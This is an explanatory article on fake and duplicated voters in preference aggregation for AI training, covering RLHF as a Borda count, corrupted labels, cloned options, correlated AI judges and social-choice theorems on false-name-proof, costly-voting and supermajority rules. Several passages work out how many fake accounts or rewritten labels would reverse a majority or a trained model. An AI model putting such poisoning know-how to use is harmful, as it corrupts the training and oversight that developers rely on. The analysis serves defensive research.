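# Fake and Duplicated Voters in Preference Aggregation for AI Alignment: What Protection Costs

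## How preferences are combined to train AI, and what fake voters can do

In AI development, preference aggregation combines the judgments of many people into one verdict on how a model should behave. Chatbot developers collect these judgments from paid workers, users and, increasingly, other AI models. They use the combined result to train a model, rank models against each other, or settle the written rules a model should follow. A "voter" here is any person or AI model whose preference counts, including paid labelers and AI judges. In each of these uses, someone who controls several accounts can have their preference counted several times. Computer scientists call the extra accounts Sybils, meaning fake or duplicate identities controlled by someone who already has a vote or should not have one.

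An aggregation rule turns many voters' preferences into one result. Some rules provably limit what Sybils can do. But a rule that responds little to fake votes also tends to respond little to genuine ones.

### From votes to a trained model

The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce outputs that a model of human preferences scores highly. The developer starts with a language model that can already write fluently, gives it a prompt, generates two answers, and asks a voter which is better. Many voters do this for many prompts, and each choice is recorded as the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer.

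The developer then fits a reward model, usually a second neural network, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. The link between these numbers and the votes is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Answers with equal scores should split the votes evenly. If A scores 1 point higher than B, A's predicted share of the votes is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, which means minimising the sum of log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser))) over all votes.

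Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself, which engineers at this stage call the policy. The policy earns the reward model's score for its answers and pays a penalty for drifting away from its starting point:

maximise: average r(answer) − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, shows that in an idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A large β therefore turns a small gap in score into a large gap in how often the model gives each answer. Suppose 52% of voters prefer A to B, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.08, and the starting model gives both answers equally often. The trained model gives A 52% of the time at β = 1, 69% at β = 10, and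 98% at β = 50.

### Why pooling votes is an election

The Bradley–Terry fit uses which response won each comparison and ignores who voted. This would be harmless if voters disagreed only through occasional inattention. When their preferences really differ, the fit still combines them into a single set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out, even though each low-income student loses much more from the omission than each of the other customers gains.

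They also proved that the fit carries out a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average share of votes it wins against the other answers, and the fitted rewards put the answers in the same order as their Borda scores. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one answer's reward to zero shows that the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate, which is its Borda score. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, so ranking answers by reward or by Borda score gives the same order.

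*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A. The Borda count awards two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a last. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Each point represents one voter preferring that option to another, so a reward model fitted without constraints to all 69 pairwise choices gives the same order, with scores of about 0.12 for C, 0.06 for B and −0.17 for A.

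Other respectable voting rules give different results. Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities and discards the narrowest one when they form a cycle, elects B. A developer who trains a reward model in the standard way gets Borda's result without having chosen Borda over these alternatives.

RLHF is equivalent to a Borda count only if the vote shares for every pair of answers are known and the reward model can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise, and this can break even basic properties. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that if scores must be a linear function of fixed features, the fitted model can rank one answer below another even when every voter prefers the first. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, point out that in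 practice most pairs get a label from at most one person. They also show that when developers collapse several labels into one majority verdict before fitting, the fit follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. (In the 23-voter example each option wins one such majority, so Copeland yields a three-way tie.) Describing RLHF as a Borda count is therefore a good first approximation, but it isn't accurate for every pipeline. Under both Borda and Copeland, a person with two accounts counts twice.

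Conitzer and colleagues conclude that developers should borrow from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences into joint decisions. Anyone who trains a model on feedback must decide whom to ask, in what form, and how to combine the replies, and social choice theorists have worked on such questions since the 1950s. Conitzer and colleagues expect this approach to make systems fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect better answers on questions of fact, since a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They don't claim that the theory offers a perfect rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that a rule which always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, and which respects unanimity, must either make one voter a dictator or let the ranking of A against B depend on what voters think of C. Because of that dependence,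 duplicated options can distort the result.

### The Sybil attack

The word "Sybil" entered computer science through research on peer-to-peer networks. These networks store copies of a file, or repeat a calculation, on several strangers' machines so one bad machine can do little harm. Douceur observed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this safeguard fails if one machine can pose as many. His colleague Brian Zill suggested the name, which comes from a book about a woman diagnosed with dissociative identity disorder.

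Douceur argues that without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible under realistic conditions. Two strangers can directly prove that they are distinct only by performing, at the same moment, a task that one of them could not manage alone. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can pass them one after another and present as many identities as he likes. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers works only until the attackers control enough members to vouch for their own fakes, after which they can admit fakes without limit. In an election, making accounts expensive therefore limits an attacker to a number of fake voters roughly proportional to his budget.

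Suppose 10,000 genuine voters compare two answers, and 5,200 choose A while 4,800 choose B. Adding 400 fake votes for B produces a tie, and adding 401 gives B the majority. The Sybil share, meaning the fraction of all cast votes that come from Sybils, is 401 in 10,401, or 3.9%. In general, a lead of m (as a fraction of the genuine votes) is reversed once the Sybil share passes m/(1 + m). That threshold is about 2% for a 51–49 split, 17% for 60–40 and 44% for 90–10.

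Adding 401 fake votes for B reverses the majority, to 5,201 to 5,200, but may not reverse the trained model. The fitted score gap at that margin is practically zero, so a policy that started out neutral stays neutral instead of learning the genuine preference for A. To produce a 52% preference for B, as large as the genuine one for A, the attacker needs 834 fake votes, or 7.7% of all votes. If the developer reduces the labels to a majority verdict before training, however, 401 fake votes are enough to reverse the model.

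### Where fake voters can get in

Conitzer and colleagues list Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI among the places where researchers have recruited human evaluators. A worker on a paid labeling platform can earn more by running several accounts, and any damage to the model is a side effect. Anyone who can register for a chatbot can use its feedback buttons, and people who create fake accounts there are more likely to want to change how the chatbot behaves. On public ranking sites, visitors compare answers from two models and their votes count toward a ranking, so developers and their fans have a reason to try to raise one model's position.

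Fake voters can also target public consultations on a model's rules. In constitutional AI, a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and an AI model judges answers against it. Some developers have asked the public what the list should contain. A fake vote on a principle can influence every judgment that the principle later guides, whereas a fake vote on a pair of answers affects one training record.

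Finally, duplicate votes can come from the AI judges themselves. A developer may ask several models to vote on which answer is better, and copying a model costs almost nothing. The developer can also fill a panel with near-duplicates by accident, without any attacker.

### Five problems that look alike

Researchers use words such as "robust" and "manipulation" for at least five different problems. The 23-voter example, in which C wins when nothing goes wrong, can illustrate all of them.

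| Problem | What changes | Borda points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | A 20, B 24, C 25 | C wins |
| Fake voter | One extra ballot: B, A, C | A 21, B 26, C 25 | B wins |
| Misreporting | One of the nine B, C, A voters writes B, A, C | A 21, B 24, C 24 | B and C tie |
| Corrupted label | One "C beats B" goes into the data as "B beats C" | A 20, B 25, C 24 | B wins |
| Cloned option | A near-copy of B joins, and everyone ranks it just below B | A 32, B 47, copy 24, C 35 | B wins |
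| Copied judges | The nine B, C, A voters are copies of one AI model and should count once | A 20, B 8, C 17 | A wins |

A defence against misreporting can be useless against fake voters. A rule is strategyproof if no single voter ever gains by misreporting preferences, and false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by also voting under extra identities. Majority voting between two options is strategyproof, because a supporter of B can do no better than vote for B, but it isn't false-name-proof. A supporter of B who adds 401 fake votes can overturn a 400-vote lead for A.

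RLHF is not strategyproof. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators have the same well-known incentive to misreport as voters under the Borda count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives a stronger result for a model in which voters can overstate the strength of their preferences. Overstating almost always benefits the voter, and overstating more brings a larger benefit, so there is no best lie. The outcome in that model is a weighted average of each voter's individual pull. Exaggeration strengthens a voter's pull, and extra accounts would presumably raise its weight, so each attack should amplify the other.

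Labels can be corrupted at random or maliciously, and random corruption is much milder. If each of the 10,000 labels has a one-in-ten chance of flipping, the expected count moves from 5,200–4,800 to 5,160–4,840. About a thousand labels are wrong, but A still leads comfortably. A malicious insider who can rewrite the records needs to change only 201 of them to make B win, about half the number of fake votes needed, because each rewritten label takes a vote from A and gives one to B. Real errors may be more harmful than random ones, however. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many recorded choices are not preferences at all, and that the inconsistency leans in particular directions. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

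Defences against malicious corruption also work against Sybils, up to a limit. For a method that uses only the pooled data, 401 fake votes are equivalent to 401 bad records. If the method tolerates arbitrary corruption of 5% of the records, it tolerates a 3.9% Sybil share, however the Sybils vote. Defences against random noise do not guarantee this, because Sybils all push the result in the same direction. Defences against Sybils do not, in turn, protect against all malicious corruption, because identity checks that stopped every fake account would still leave the insider free to rewrite genuine votes.

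For cloned options, Halpern and colleagues describe a training method that gives less weight to answers that are close together, and *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) is devoted to the problem. These weights apply to answers, so a person with 401 accounts keeps all 401 votes. Discounting voters who vote alike would also discount the 5,200 genuine supporters of A, and a careful attacker could avoid the discount by making his accounts differ. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar defence in federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model by pooling model updates instead of patient records. The defence discounts similar updates, and it gave identical Sybils zero weight even when they made up 60% of participants. Once each Sybil added its own random noise, the honest hospitals looked more alike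 than the fakes did, and five Sybils went from about a third of the total weight to all of it within 16 training rounds. Robust averaging rules withstood that attack, but only while the Sybils were a minority. The numbers don't transfer to voting, but the reason for the failure probably does, since honest people who share a view will resemble each other too.

Copied AI judges are the hardest to place, because a judge can be a duplicate in effect without being a fake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers label language-inference problems and compared them with the majority view of 100 people per problem. He converted the overlap in their mistakes into an effective number of independent votes:

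effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth only 2.2 independent judges. Exact copies have a correlation of 1, so any number of them is worth one vote. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a smaller loss, with ten judges worth about 3.5, but more overlap among the most accurate frontier models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more overlap among accurate models, and among models from the same developer, so using better judges may not solve the problem.

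An identity check would not help, because it would correctly pass all nine of Kohli's judges. Reweighting also did little, as established aggregation methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to the overlap, even with access to the correct answers. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives a reason to expect that the votes alone cannot provide a general fix. Two identical reports may come from one source read twice or from two independent sources that happen to agree, and their text is not in general enough to determine which. The aggregator also needs information about where each report came from. However, Bara's argument concerns votes as evidence about a fact. When votes express what people want, two people who reached the same preference by reading the same newspaper still deserve two votes.

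### Measuring protection and its price

Most theorems on these problems use social welfare, which is the average satisfaction of the genuine voters with the result. In the 10,000-voter example, if each genuine voter's satisfaction is 1 when their preferred answer wins and 0 when it loses, majority voting gives a welfare of 0.52, or 0.48 after a successful attack. Suboptimality is the best achievable welfare minus the actual welfare, here 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The approximation ratio is the actual welfare divided by the best achievable welfare, here 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. Theorists usually quote the worst ratio over all the cases a theorem covers, and some invert it, so that larger numbers are worse.

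Experimenters more often report accuracy, the share of cases in which a reward model or panel matches a reference answer, such as the choice a human made on a comparison outside the training data. High accuracy does not guarantee high welfare. A reward model that correctly predicts that most customers are indifferent to the Pell Grant is accurate, but a chatbot trained with it still serves the population badly.

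The remaining measure, clean cost, is the performance a robust rule gives up, compared with the best ordinary rule, when there is no attack. The comparison is with an ordinary rule rather than an ideal one so that the measure excludes losses any rule would suffer. Some loss is unavoidable because pairwise votes reveal which answer people prefer but not how much they care. Halpern and colleagues report that with one comparison per voter, every possible rule has a worst case in which the ideal welfare is about η/2 times what the rule achieves, where η is large when votes respond sharply to differences in satisfaction. For the Borda winner, the worst-case factor is at least about η.

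A coin toss ignores the votes, so no number of fake voters can sway it, and it gives the 10,000 voters an expected welfare of 0.50. With a 52–48 split, majority voting gives 0.52 without a successful attack and 0.48 with one, so the coin toss is better only if attacks succeed more than half the time. When there is no attack, using the coin toss instead of majority voting lowers welfare by 0.02. With a 90–10 split, the break-even point is still one half, but that loss rises to 0.40, and the attacker needs 8,001 fake voters instead of 401.

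## Proofs about rules under which extra identities gain nothing

Deciding by coin toss gives nobody a reason to open a second account, but it ignores everyone's votes. Economists and computer scientists have shown that a voting rule can do barely better than a coin toss if people are to gain nothing from opening extra accounts, unless the designer can assume something about what voters want, what accounts cost or who knows whom.

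### From auctions to votes

The problem first came up in auctions that sell several items at once. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example with two items that are worth having only as a pair. One bidder values the pair at $100 and another at $80. The items go to the bids with the highest total, and each winner pays the smallest amount that would still have won. If both bid honestly, the $100 bidder wins and pays $80. But the $80 bidder can register two accounts and bid $80 for one item from each. Those bids total $160, so they win. Each account could have bid $20 and still won, so each pays $20, and the bidder pays $40 in total for a pair she values at $80.

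Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, who introduced false-name-proofness, proved that no false-name-proof auction of this kind always gives the items to the people who value them most. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo note in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice* that the conflict arises when bidders must also never lose by taking part. A crude remedy is to sell everything as one lot at the second-highest bid, because a second account can then only raise the price. This remedy isn't available in an ordinary vote, which has no prices to adjust.

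Two conditions carry over to voting. Let P be the ballots cast, including voter i's honest ballot, and let f(P) be the result.

- False-name-proofness: voter i likes f(P) at least as much as f(P plus any extra ballots).
- Participation: voter i likes f(P) at least as much as f(P without i's ballot).

Both conditions must hold for every voter and every possible set of ballots. If the rule involves chance, "likes" refers to expected satisfaction. Without the participation condition, a designer could deter second votes by making voting itself unpleasant, for instance by giving people their least favourite option whenever they vote.

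### Why a majority counts for nothing

If a voting rule satisfies false-name-proofness and participation, a second copy of a ballot never changes the result. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025) prove this in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* by comparing the results before and after a copy of Ann's ballot is added. By false-name-proofness, Ann can't prefer the new result, or she would gain by casting the copy herself. By participation, a newcomer with Ann's preferences can't prefer the old result, or he would gain by staying at home. Since they share the same preferences and never rank two options equally, the two results must be the same.

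Repeating the step shows that 999 identical ballots have the same effect as one. The rule uses only the ballots, which look the same whether they came from 999 people or from one person with 999 accounts. A rule that prevents a cheat from gaining influence through extra ballots therefore also prevents an honest majority from gaining influence through its size.

Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, worked out which rules are left. He allowed rules to use chance, and required them to be anonymous (all ballots count alike) and neutral (all options count alike). The rules that satisfy both conditions are exactly those of the following form:

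1. With some probability k, which can be anything from 0 to 1, choose an option uniformly at random.
2. With probability 1 − k, draw a pair of options uniformly at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same option of the two, choose that option. Otherwise, flip a fair coin between them.

The proof for two options uses P(a, b), the probability that A wins with a votes for A and b votes for B. Adding copies of a vote doesn't change this probability, so P(999, 1) = P(1, 1), which is one half by neutrality. The designer has a choice only when all voters agree, and can then give their option any probability from one half (k = 1, a pure coin toss) to one (k = 0).

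The k = 0 version is called the unanimity rule, and Conitzer and Yokoo check that a supporter of A gains nothing from extra accounts under it. If nobody else votes for B, her one honest vote is enough for A to win. If other people have voted for both options, she cannot change the result. If everyone else has voted for B, her first vote forces a coin toss and further votes have no effect.

A unanimous favorite wins less often when there are more options. With ten options, it wins only 20% of the time even at k = 0, because the random pair must include it. In the 23-voter example from the previous section, the voters disagree about every pair, so every rule in Conitzer's class gives A, B and C a one-third chance each.

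### 999 voters against one

Suppose 999 people prefer A and one prefers B. The table gives the social welfare of these 1,000 genuine voters under three rules, again counting 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The random-ballot rule picks one ballot at random and chooses the outcome that ballot prefers. Conitzer and Yokoo mention that this rule is strategyproof but not false-name-proof, because each extra account gives a voter another chance of being picked.

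| Situation | Majority | Unanimity rule | Random ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 for A, 1 for B, no fakes | 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.998 |
| The B voter adds 999 accounts | 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| All 1,000 for A, no fakes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All 1,000 for A, an outsider adds one vote for B | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.999 |

In the 999–1 case, the clean cost of the unanimity rule is 0.499, about half of what the voters could have had. In return, the lone dissenter gains nothing by opening 999 more accounts, which would have won him the vote under majority rule.

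The last row shows a weakness of the unanimity rule. False-name-proofness removes the gain from a *second* vote, but an outsider who should have no vote counts as an ordinary voter in the theorem, and his first fake account turns a unanimous decision into a coin toss. Under majority rule he would need 1,000 accounts to do the same. So a false-name-proof rule can be much easier to sabotage than an ordinary one, and it suits settings where outsiders can't get in but members might vote twice.

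A lottery is less strange for a language model than for a parliament. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chance already plays a part in these models' answers, and that on a controversial question it may be fairer not to give the same answer every time. But a fair lottery would presumably give a view held by 999 people more weight than a view held by one, which a false-name-proof lottery between two options cannot do.

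Conitzer's theorem covers a single decision, whereas in RLHF developers fit a reward model to thousands. Where only one person labels each pair of answers, that label is automatically unanimous, so the unanimity rule would accept it. Someone with 400 accounts could then label 400 times as many pairs, and the theorem does not cover how that would affect the reward model.

### The 2025 impossibility theorem

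Conitzer's version of false-name-proofness protects against any extra ballots, including ones that differ from the cheat's own. Bonifacio and Fioravanti study a weaker version that covers only exact copies, such as those cast by someone who keeps refreshing a web page and clicking the same button. When voters may hold any preferences, no rule that avoids chance satisfies weak false-name-proofness, participation and neutrality together. The simplest obstacle is a 1–1 tie between two options. Swapping the options' names leaves the same set of ballots, but a neutral rule would have to change the winner.

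They then turn to votes that choose a *set* of items, such as the principles that go into a model's constitution. Here they ask only for neutrality between items, not between whole sets, and they still prove that no rule can meet five conditions at once. A designer can give up any one of the five, because for each there is a rule that meets the other four:

| Condition | In plain words | A rule that meets only the other four |
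|---|---|---|
| Ontoness | Any set of principles can win, given the right ballots | Always adopt every principle |
| Tops-onliness | Only each voter's favourite set matters | Look at voters who rank "adopt everything" second. If they share a favourite, adopt it; otherwise adopt everything |
| Weak false-name-proofness | Nobody gains by repeating their own ballot | Adopt the favourite set of the voter with the lowest registration number |
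| Participation | Nobody gains by staying away | List the different favourite sets, and adopt the principles that appear in exactly one |
| Object neutrality | Renaming the principles only renames the result | Rank all sets in advance, and adopt the highest-ranked set that is anyone's favourite |

The core of the proof is a disagreement between two voters. Bonifacio and Fioravanti first show that a lone voter must get her favourite set, at least for sets of a certain size. In the simplest case, one voter wants only principle x and another wants only principle y. The rule can't adopt x alone or y alone, because swapping the names x and y gives the same two ballots but would have to change the result. A compromise, such as adopting both, fails because the x voter may think that having both is the worst possible outcome. She would then do better by not voting and letting the other voter have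 y.

Most of the rules in the table serve only to prove that the conditions are independent. Giving up object neutrality looks like the most practical choice, since developers often have reason to favour some results in advance. Rules that favour the status quo give up this condition, and some of them also avoid Conitzer's limits. For example, "choose A unless every voter prefers B" involves no coin toss, and nobody gains from extra votes under it.

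### Restricting what voters may want

The proof relies on a voter who hates the compromise, so one way around it is to assume that no such voters exist. Suppose people are choosing how cautious a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Their preferences are single-peaked if each person has an ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it in either direction. For this case, *False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) characterises the false-name-proof rules that treat all voters alike and never choose a setting when another would be better for some voters and worse for none.

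These rules fix a target in advance. If the target lies between the lowest and highest ideal settings, it wins; otherwise, the ideal setting nearest to it wins. Suppose 999 people want 3, one wants 8, and the target is 5. The result is 5, and the person who wants 8 can't move it by adding accounts to vote for 10. The median, the usual choice for such votes, would have given 3. The size of the majority still doesn't affect the result, but its members end up 2 points from their ideal instead of facing a coin toss between 3 and 8.

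Conitzer and Yokoo saw little hope in restricting preferences, because the negative result already holds with two options, where there is nothing to restrict. Their point still holds, since with only two settings the target is one of them and wins unless every voter wants the other. The target rule therefore avoids Conitzer's theorem by giving up neutrality, and single-peaked preferences make that loss tolerable when there are many settings.

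Single-peaked preferences are plausible when users adjust one setting, such as caution or length. The assumption doesn't fit labelers who compare two free-text answers that differ in many ways. Even with one setting, some users may prefer both a strict chatbot and a permissive one to something in between.

For sets of principles, the corresponding assumption is separability, which means that adding a principle you like improves the set, whatever else is in it. Bonifacio and Fioravanti cite a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó on rules that are false-name-proof, strategyproof and able to produce every set. Under such a rule, each principle must require either just one vote or the vote of every participant. In a consultation with 1,000 participants, one account could therefore add a principle or block it, depending on which quota the designer chose.

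Weak false-name-proofness allows rules that look more reasonable, such as adopting the principles that appear in more than half of the *different* favourite sets. But one extra account can still change the outcome under this rule. Suppose 999 people want only x and one wants only y. There are two different favourite sets, neither principle appears in more than half of them, and the rule adopts nothing. If the person who wants y opens a second account and votes for y and z, then y appears in two of the three sets, and the rule adopts only y, exactly as he wanted. This works because his second ballot differs from his first; the rule would have ignored a copy.

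Separability is also a strong assumption to make about voters' preferences over a constitution. Someone may like "Keep answers short" and "explain every step" individually but not want both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if voters may hold even one non-separable preference, some of the rules that worked before will give somebody a reason to abstain.

### Charging for extra votes

All these results assume that extra accounts are free. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) drops that assumption for a choice between two options. Each voter's first vote is free, every further vote costs c, and getting one's preferred option is worth 1. A rule is then false-name-proof if the cost of an extra vote always outweighs the benefit.

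Let x_A and x_B be the votes for each option, with A level or ahead. Wagman and Conitzer's rule chooses A with probability

P(A wins) = min{1, ½ + c(x_A − x_B)}

and chooses A for certain if B has no votes at all. An extra vote raises A's chance by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. No neutral rule that satisfies participation can follow the majority more closely. A tie has to give one half, and if any single vote after that added more than c, somebody would buy it.

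The majority is certain to win once its lead reaches 1/(2c) votes. At c = 0.01 that is 50 votes, so A is certain to win at both 999–1 and 5,200–4,800, and the clean cost is zero. At c = 0.0001 the required lead is 5,000 votes, and A's chance of winning is only 60% at 999–1 and 54% at 5,200–4,800.

Wagman's *Essays on Privacy, Information, and Anonymous Transactions* (2009) proves in full that the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This happens because the lead needed for chance to stop affecting the result doesn't depend on the number of voters, while the typical lead grows with it, roughly as its square root even when the population is evenly split. With an even split and c = 0.01, the rule picks the wrong option about 10% of the time with 10,000 voters and 1% of the time with a million. With c = 0.0001, it is wrong about 42%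 of the time with a million voters.

The rule therefore depends on c, the price of an account relative to what winning is worth to the buyer. If an account costs 10 cents, c is 0.01 for someone who would pay $10 to get their way and 0.0001 for someone who would pay $1,000. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) confirms that costs may differ between voters as long as the designer uses a c that is a lower bound on all of them, so the most motivated attacker determines the c used for everyone.

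Their 2014 paper also covers accounts that get cheaper in bulk, as they would for anyone who creates them with a script. If c(t) is the total cost of holding t accounts, A's chance of winning is ½ + c(x_A) − c(x_B), provided this value stays below 1 even when B has a single vote. Suppose the second account costs 0.005 and the total cost grows with the square root of the number of extra accounts. A then wins a 5,200–4,800 vote 51% of the time. If every extra account cost 0.005, A would be certain to win.

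Attackers can also split the price of extra votes. If k supporters of A do this, each pays c/k per extra vote and all of them benefit, so each extra vote can safely add only c/k to A's chance of winning. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against such groups replaces c(x_A − x_B) with the sum of c/k for k from x_B to x_A − 1. At c = 0.01, this gives A a 57% chance at 999–1 and 50.1% at 5,200–4,800. Adding voters no longer makes the rule more accurate, and if true support for A is anywhere between a third and two thirds, it picks the wrong option at least 49% of the time in a very large electorate. This is a pessimistic case because it assumes that the group can hold its members to the deal, though an organised fan community might come close to doing so.

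A small positive c is realistic for volunteers who rate chatbot answers, and the rule could work well when nobody cares much about the result. The model does not fit paid labelers, because a second account earns its owner a second income. That makes c negative, and no way of counting votes can make the account unprofitable. The results for more than two options are also limited. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for three options only by assuming that voters care only about their favourite and that every option gets at least one vote. For four or more options, they offer only bounds and a computational method.

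### Using the social network

A designer who knows how accounts are connected can try to exclude the fakes and then use ordinary majority voting. *False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks* (Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues, 2010) relies on the fact that it is easy to create accounts and link them to each other, but hard to get strangers to link to them. Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate the setting with Facebook's 2009 user poll about its terms of use.

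If a cheat can link his fakes only to his own accounts, every path from the rest of the network to the fakes runs through his real account, so removing that account would cut them off. If two people conspire, they can link the fakes to both of their real accounts, and both would have to be removed. The designer starts from some accounts she trusts to be genuine and picks the largest conspiracy she considers plausible, say k people. She excludes every account that removing k or fewer others would cut off from the trusted ones, then repeats this on the remaining accounts until nothing changes. Without the repetition, excluded fakes could still connect other accounts to the trusted ones and prevent those accounts from being excluded.

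Even without an attack, the filter can exclude genuine people with few connections. With k = 2, a newcomer who has two friends on the platform loses her vote unless she is one of the trusted accounts or is linked directly to one. This may do little harm if such people vote like everyone else. If they don't, excluding them can change the outcome. In the 5,200–4,800 example, excluding 401 genuine supporters of A reverses the result, just as adding 401 fake votes for B would.

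The method could suit a social media company that polls its own users, though it depends on people declining friend requests from accounts they don't recognise. Each user who accepts a request from a fake account gives the attacker another link to real users, and a patient attacker with more than k such links can defeat the filter. Labeling platforms, chatbot feedback buttons and panels of AI judges usually have no friendship network.

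Brill, Conitzer and colleagues study a related problem, in which a system combines the opinions of informed users in a network into a recommendation for someone who has no opinion yet. They require that a user's fake accounts never reduce the weight of anyone else's opinion. They show that no method that meets this requirement is best for every network, so even a designer who can see all the connections must choose which networks to serve well.

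## Proofs about rules that favour the status quo

A designer who can't keep every fake account out can still limit what the fakes achieve. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some Sybils will always vote, and try to stop them from changing whatever is already in place. They treat every vote as a choice between the status quo and one or more changes, and they want a voting rule to have two properties:

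- Safety: Sybils can't force a change that genuine voters reject. More exactly, a change wins only if it would also have won among the genuine voters alone, under an ordinary rule such as majority voting.
- Liveness: genuine voters can still make a change that Sybils oppose. However the Sybils vote, the genuine voters have some way of voting that brings the change about.

Safety alone is easy to achieve, because a rule that always keeps the status quo is safe. Majority voting satisfies liveness as long as Sybils cast fewer than half the votes, but it is not safe, because a single Sybil can decide a close vote.

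Both properties concern the Sybils as a group. An individual may still gain from a second account when the vote is close, so these rules are generally not false-name-proof. Tolerating that gain is part of how they escape Conitzer's result, under which the size of a majority has no effect on the outcome. Shahaf and colleagues attribute the escape to the status quo, which gives a rule a better fallback than a coin toss. But a status quo is not enough by itself, since the rule "choose A unless every voter prefers B" has one and still ignores how large the majority for B is.

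### The supermajority rule and the one-third limit

Shahaf and colleagues raise the threshold for a yes-or-no vote on a single change. Suppose Sybils cast a share s of all votes, and a change needs more than 1/2 + t of all votes to pass.

For safety, the worst case is that every Sybil votes for the change. If exactly half of the genuine voters also vote for it, the change receives s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2 of the vote. That must not be enough to pass, so t has to be at least s/2.

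The worst case for liveness is that every Sybil votes against the change. Even if all genuine voters support it, the change then receives only 1 − s of the vote. This share must exceed 1/2 + t, so t must be below 1/2 − s.

A suitable t exists only if s/2 is less than 1/2 − s, which means that s must be below one third. Choosing the lowest safe threshold gives these figures:

| Sybil share allowed for | Threshold | Genuine support needed if all those Sybils oppose the change |
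|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| 33.3% | 66.7% | Out of reach |

The last column is the threshold divided by the genuine share of the votes. At 20%, for example, a change needs 60 votes in every 100, and all 60 must come from the 80 genuine voters.

The welfare loss without Sybils comes from the middle column. With 10,000 genuine voters, no Sybils and a 60% threshold, a change with 5,900 supporters fails. Social welfare is then 0.41 instead of 0.59, a loss of 0.18. The largest possible loss is 2t, which equals the Sybil share the designer allowed for, here 0.20. There is no loss if most voters prefer the status quo, or if more than 60% want the change. A 999–1 vote for change passes, whereas the unanimity rule would have left the decision to a coin toss.

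How much protection voters get depends on which option is already in place. Suppose 10,000 voters prefer A to B by 5,200 to 4,800, and an option needs more than 52% of the vote to replace the status quo. If A is the status quo, an attacker needs 834 fake votes to install B, compared with 401 under majority rule. If B is the status quo, the attacker needs no fake votes to keep it in place, because A has exactly 52%.

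No way of counting ballots can guarantee both safety and liveness once Sybils cast one third of the votes. Suppose 200 votes are for a change and 100 against, and the designer knows that 100 of the 300 come from Sybils. If all the genuine voters want the change and the Sybils oppose it, liveness requires the change to pass. If Sybils cast half of the votes in favour and the genuine voters split 100–100, safety requires it to fail. The ballots are the same in both cases. Shahaf and colleagues note that the same fraction appears in the theory of Byzantine failures, which concerns computer networks where some machines may behave arbitrarily. Above one third, a high enough threshold still prevents the Sybils from forcing a change, but they can veto every change.

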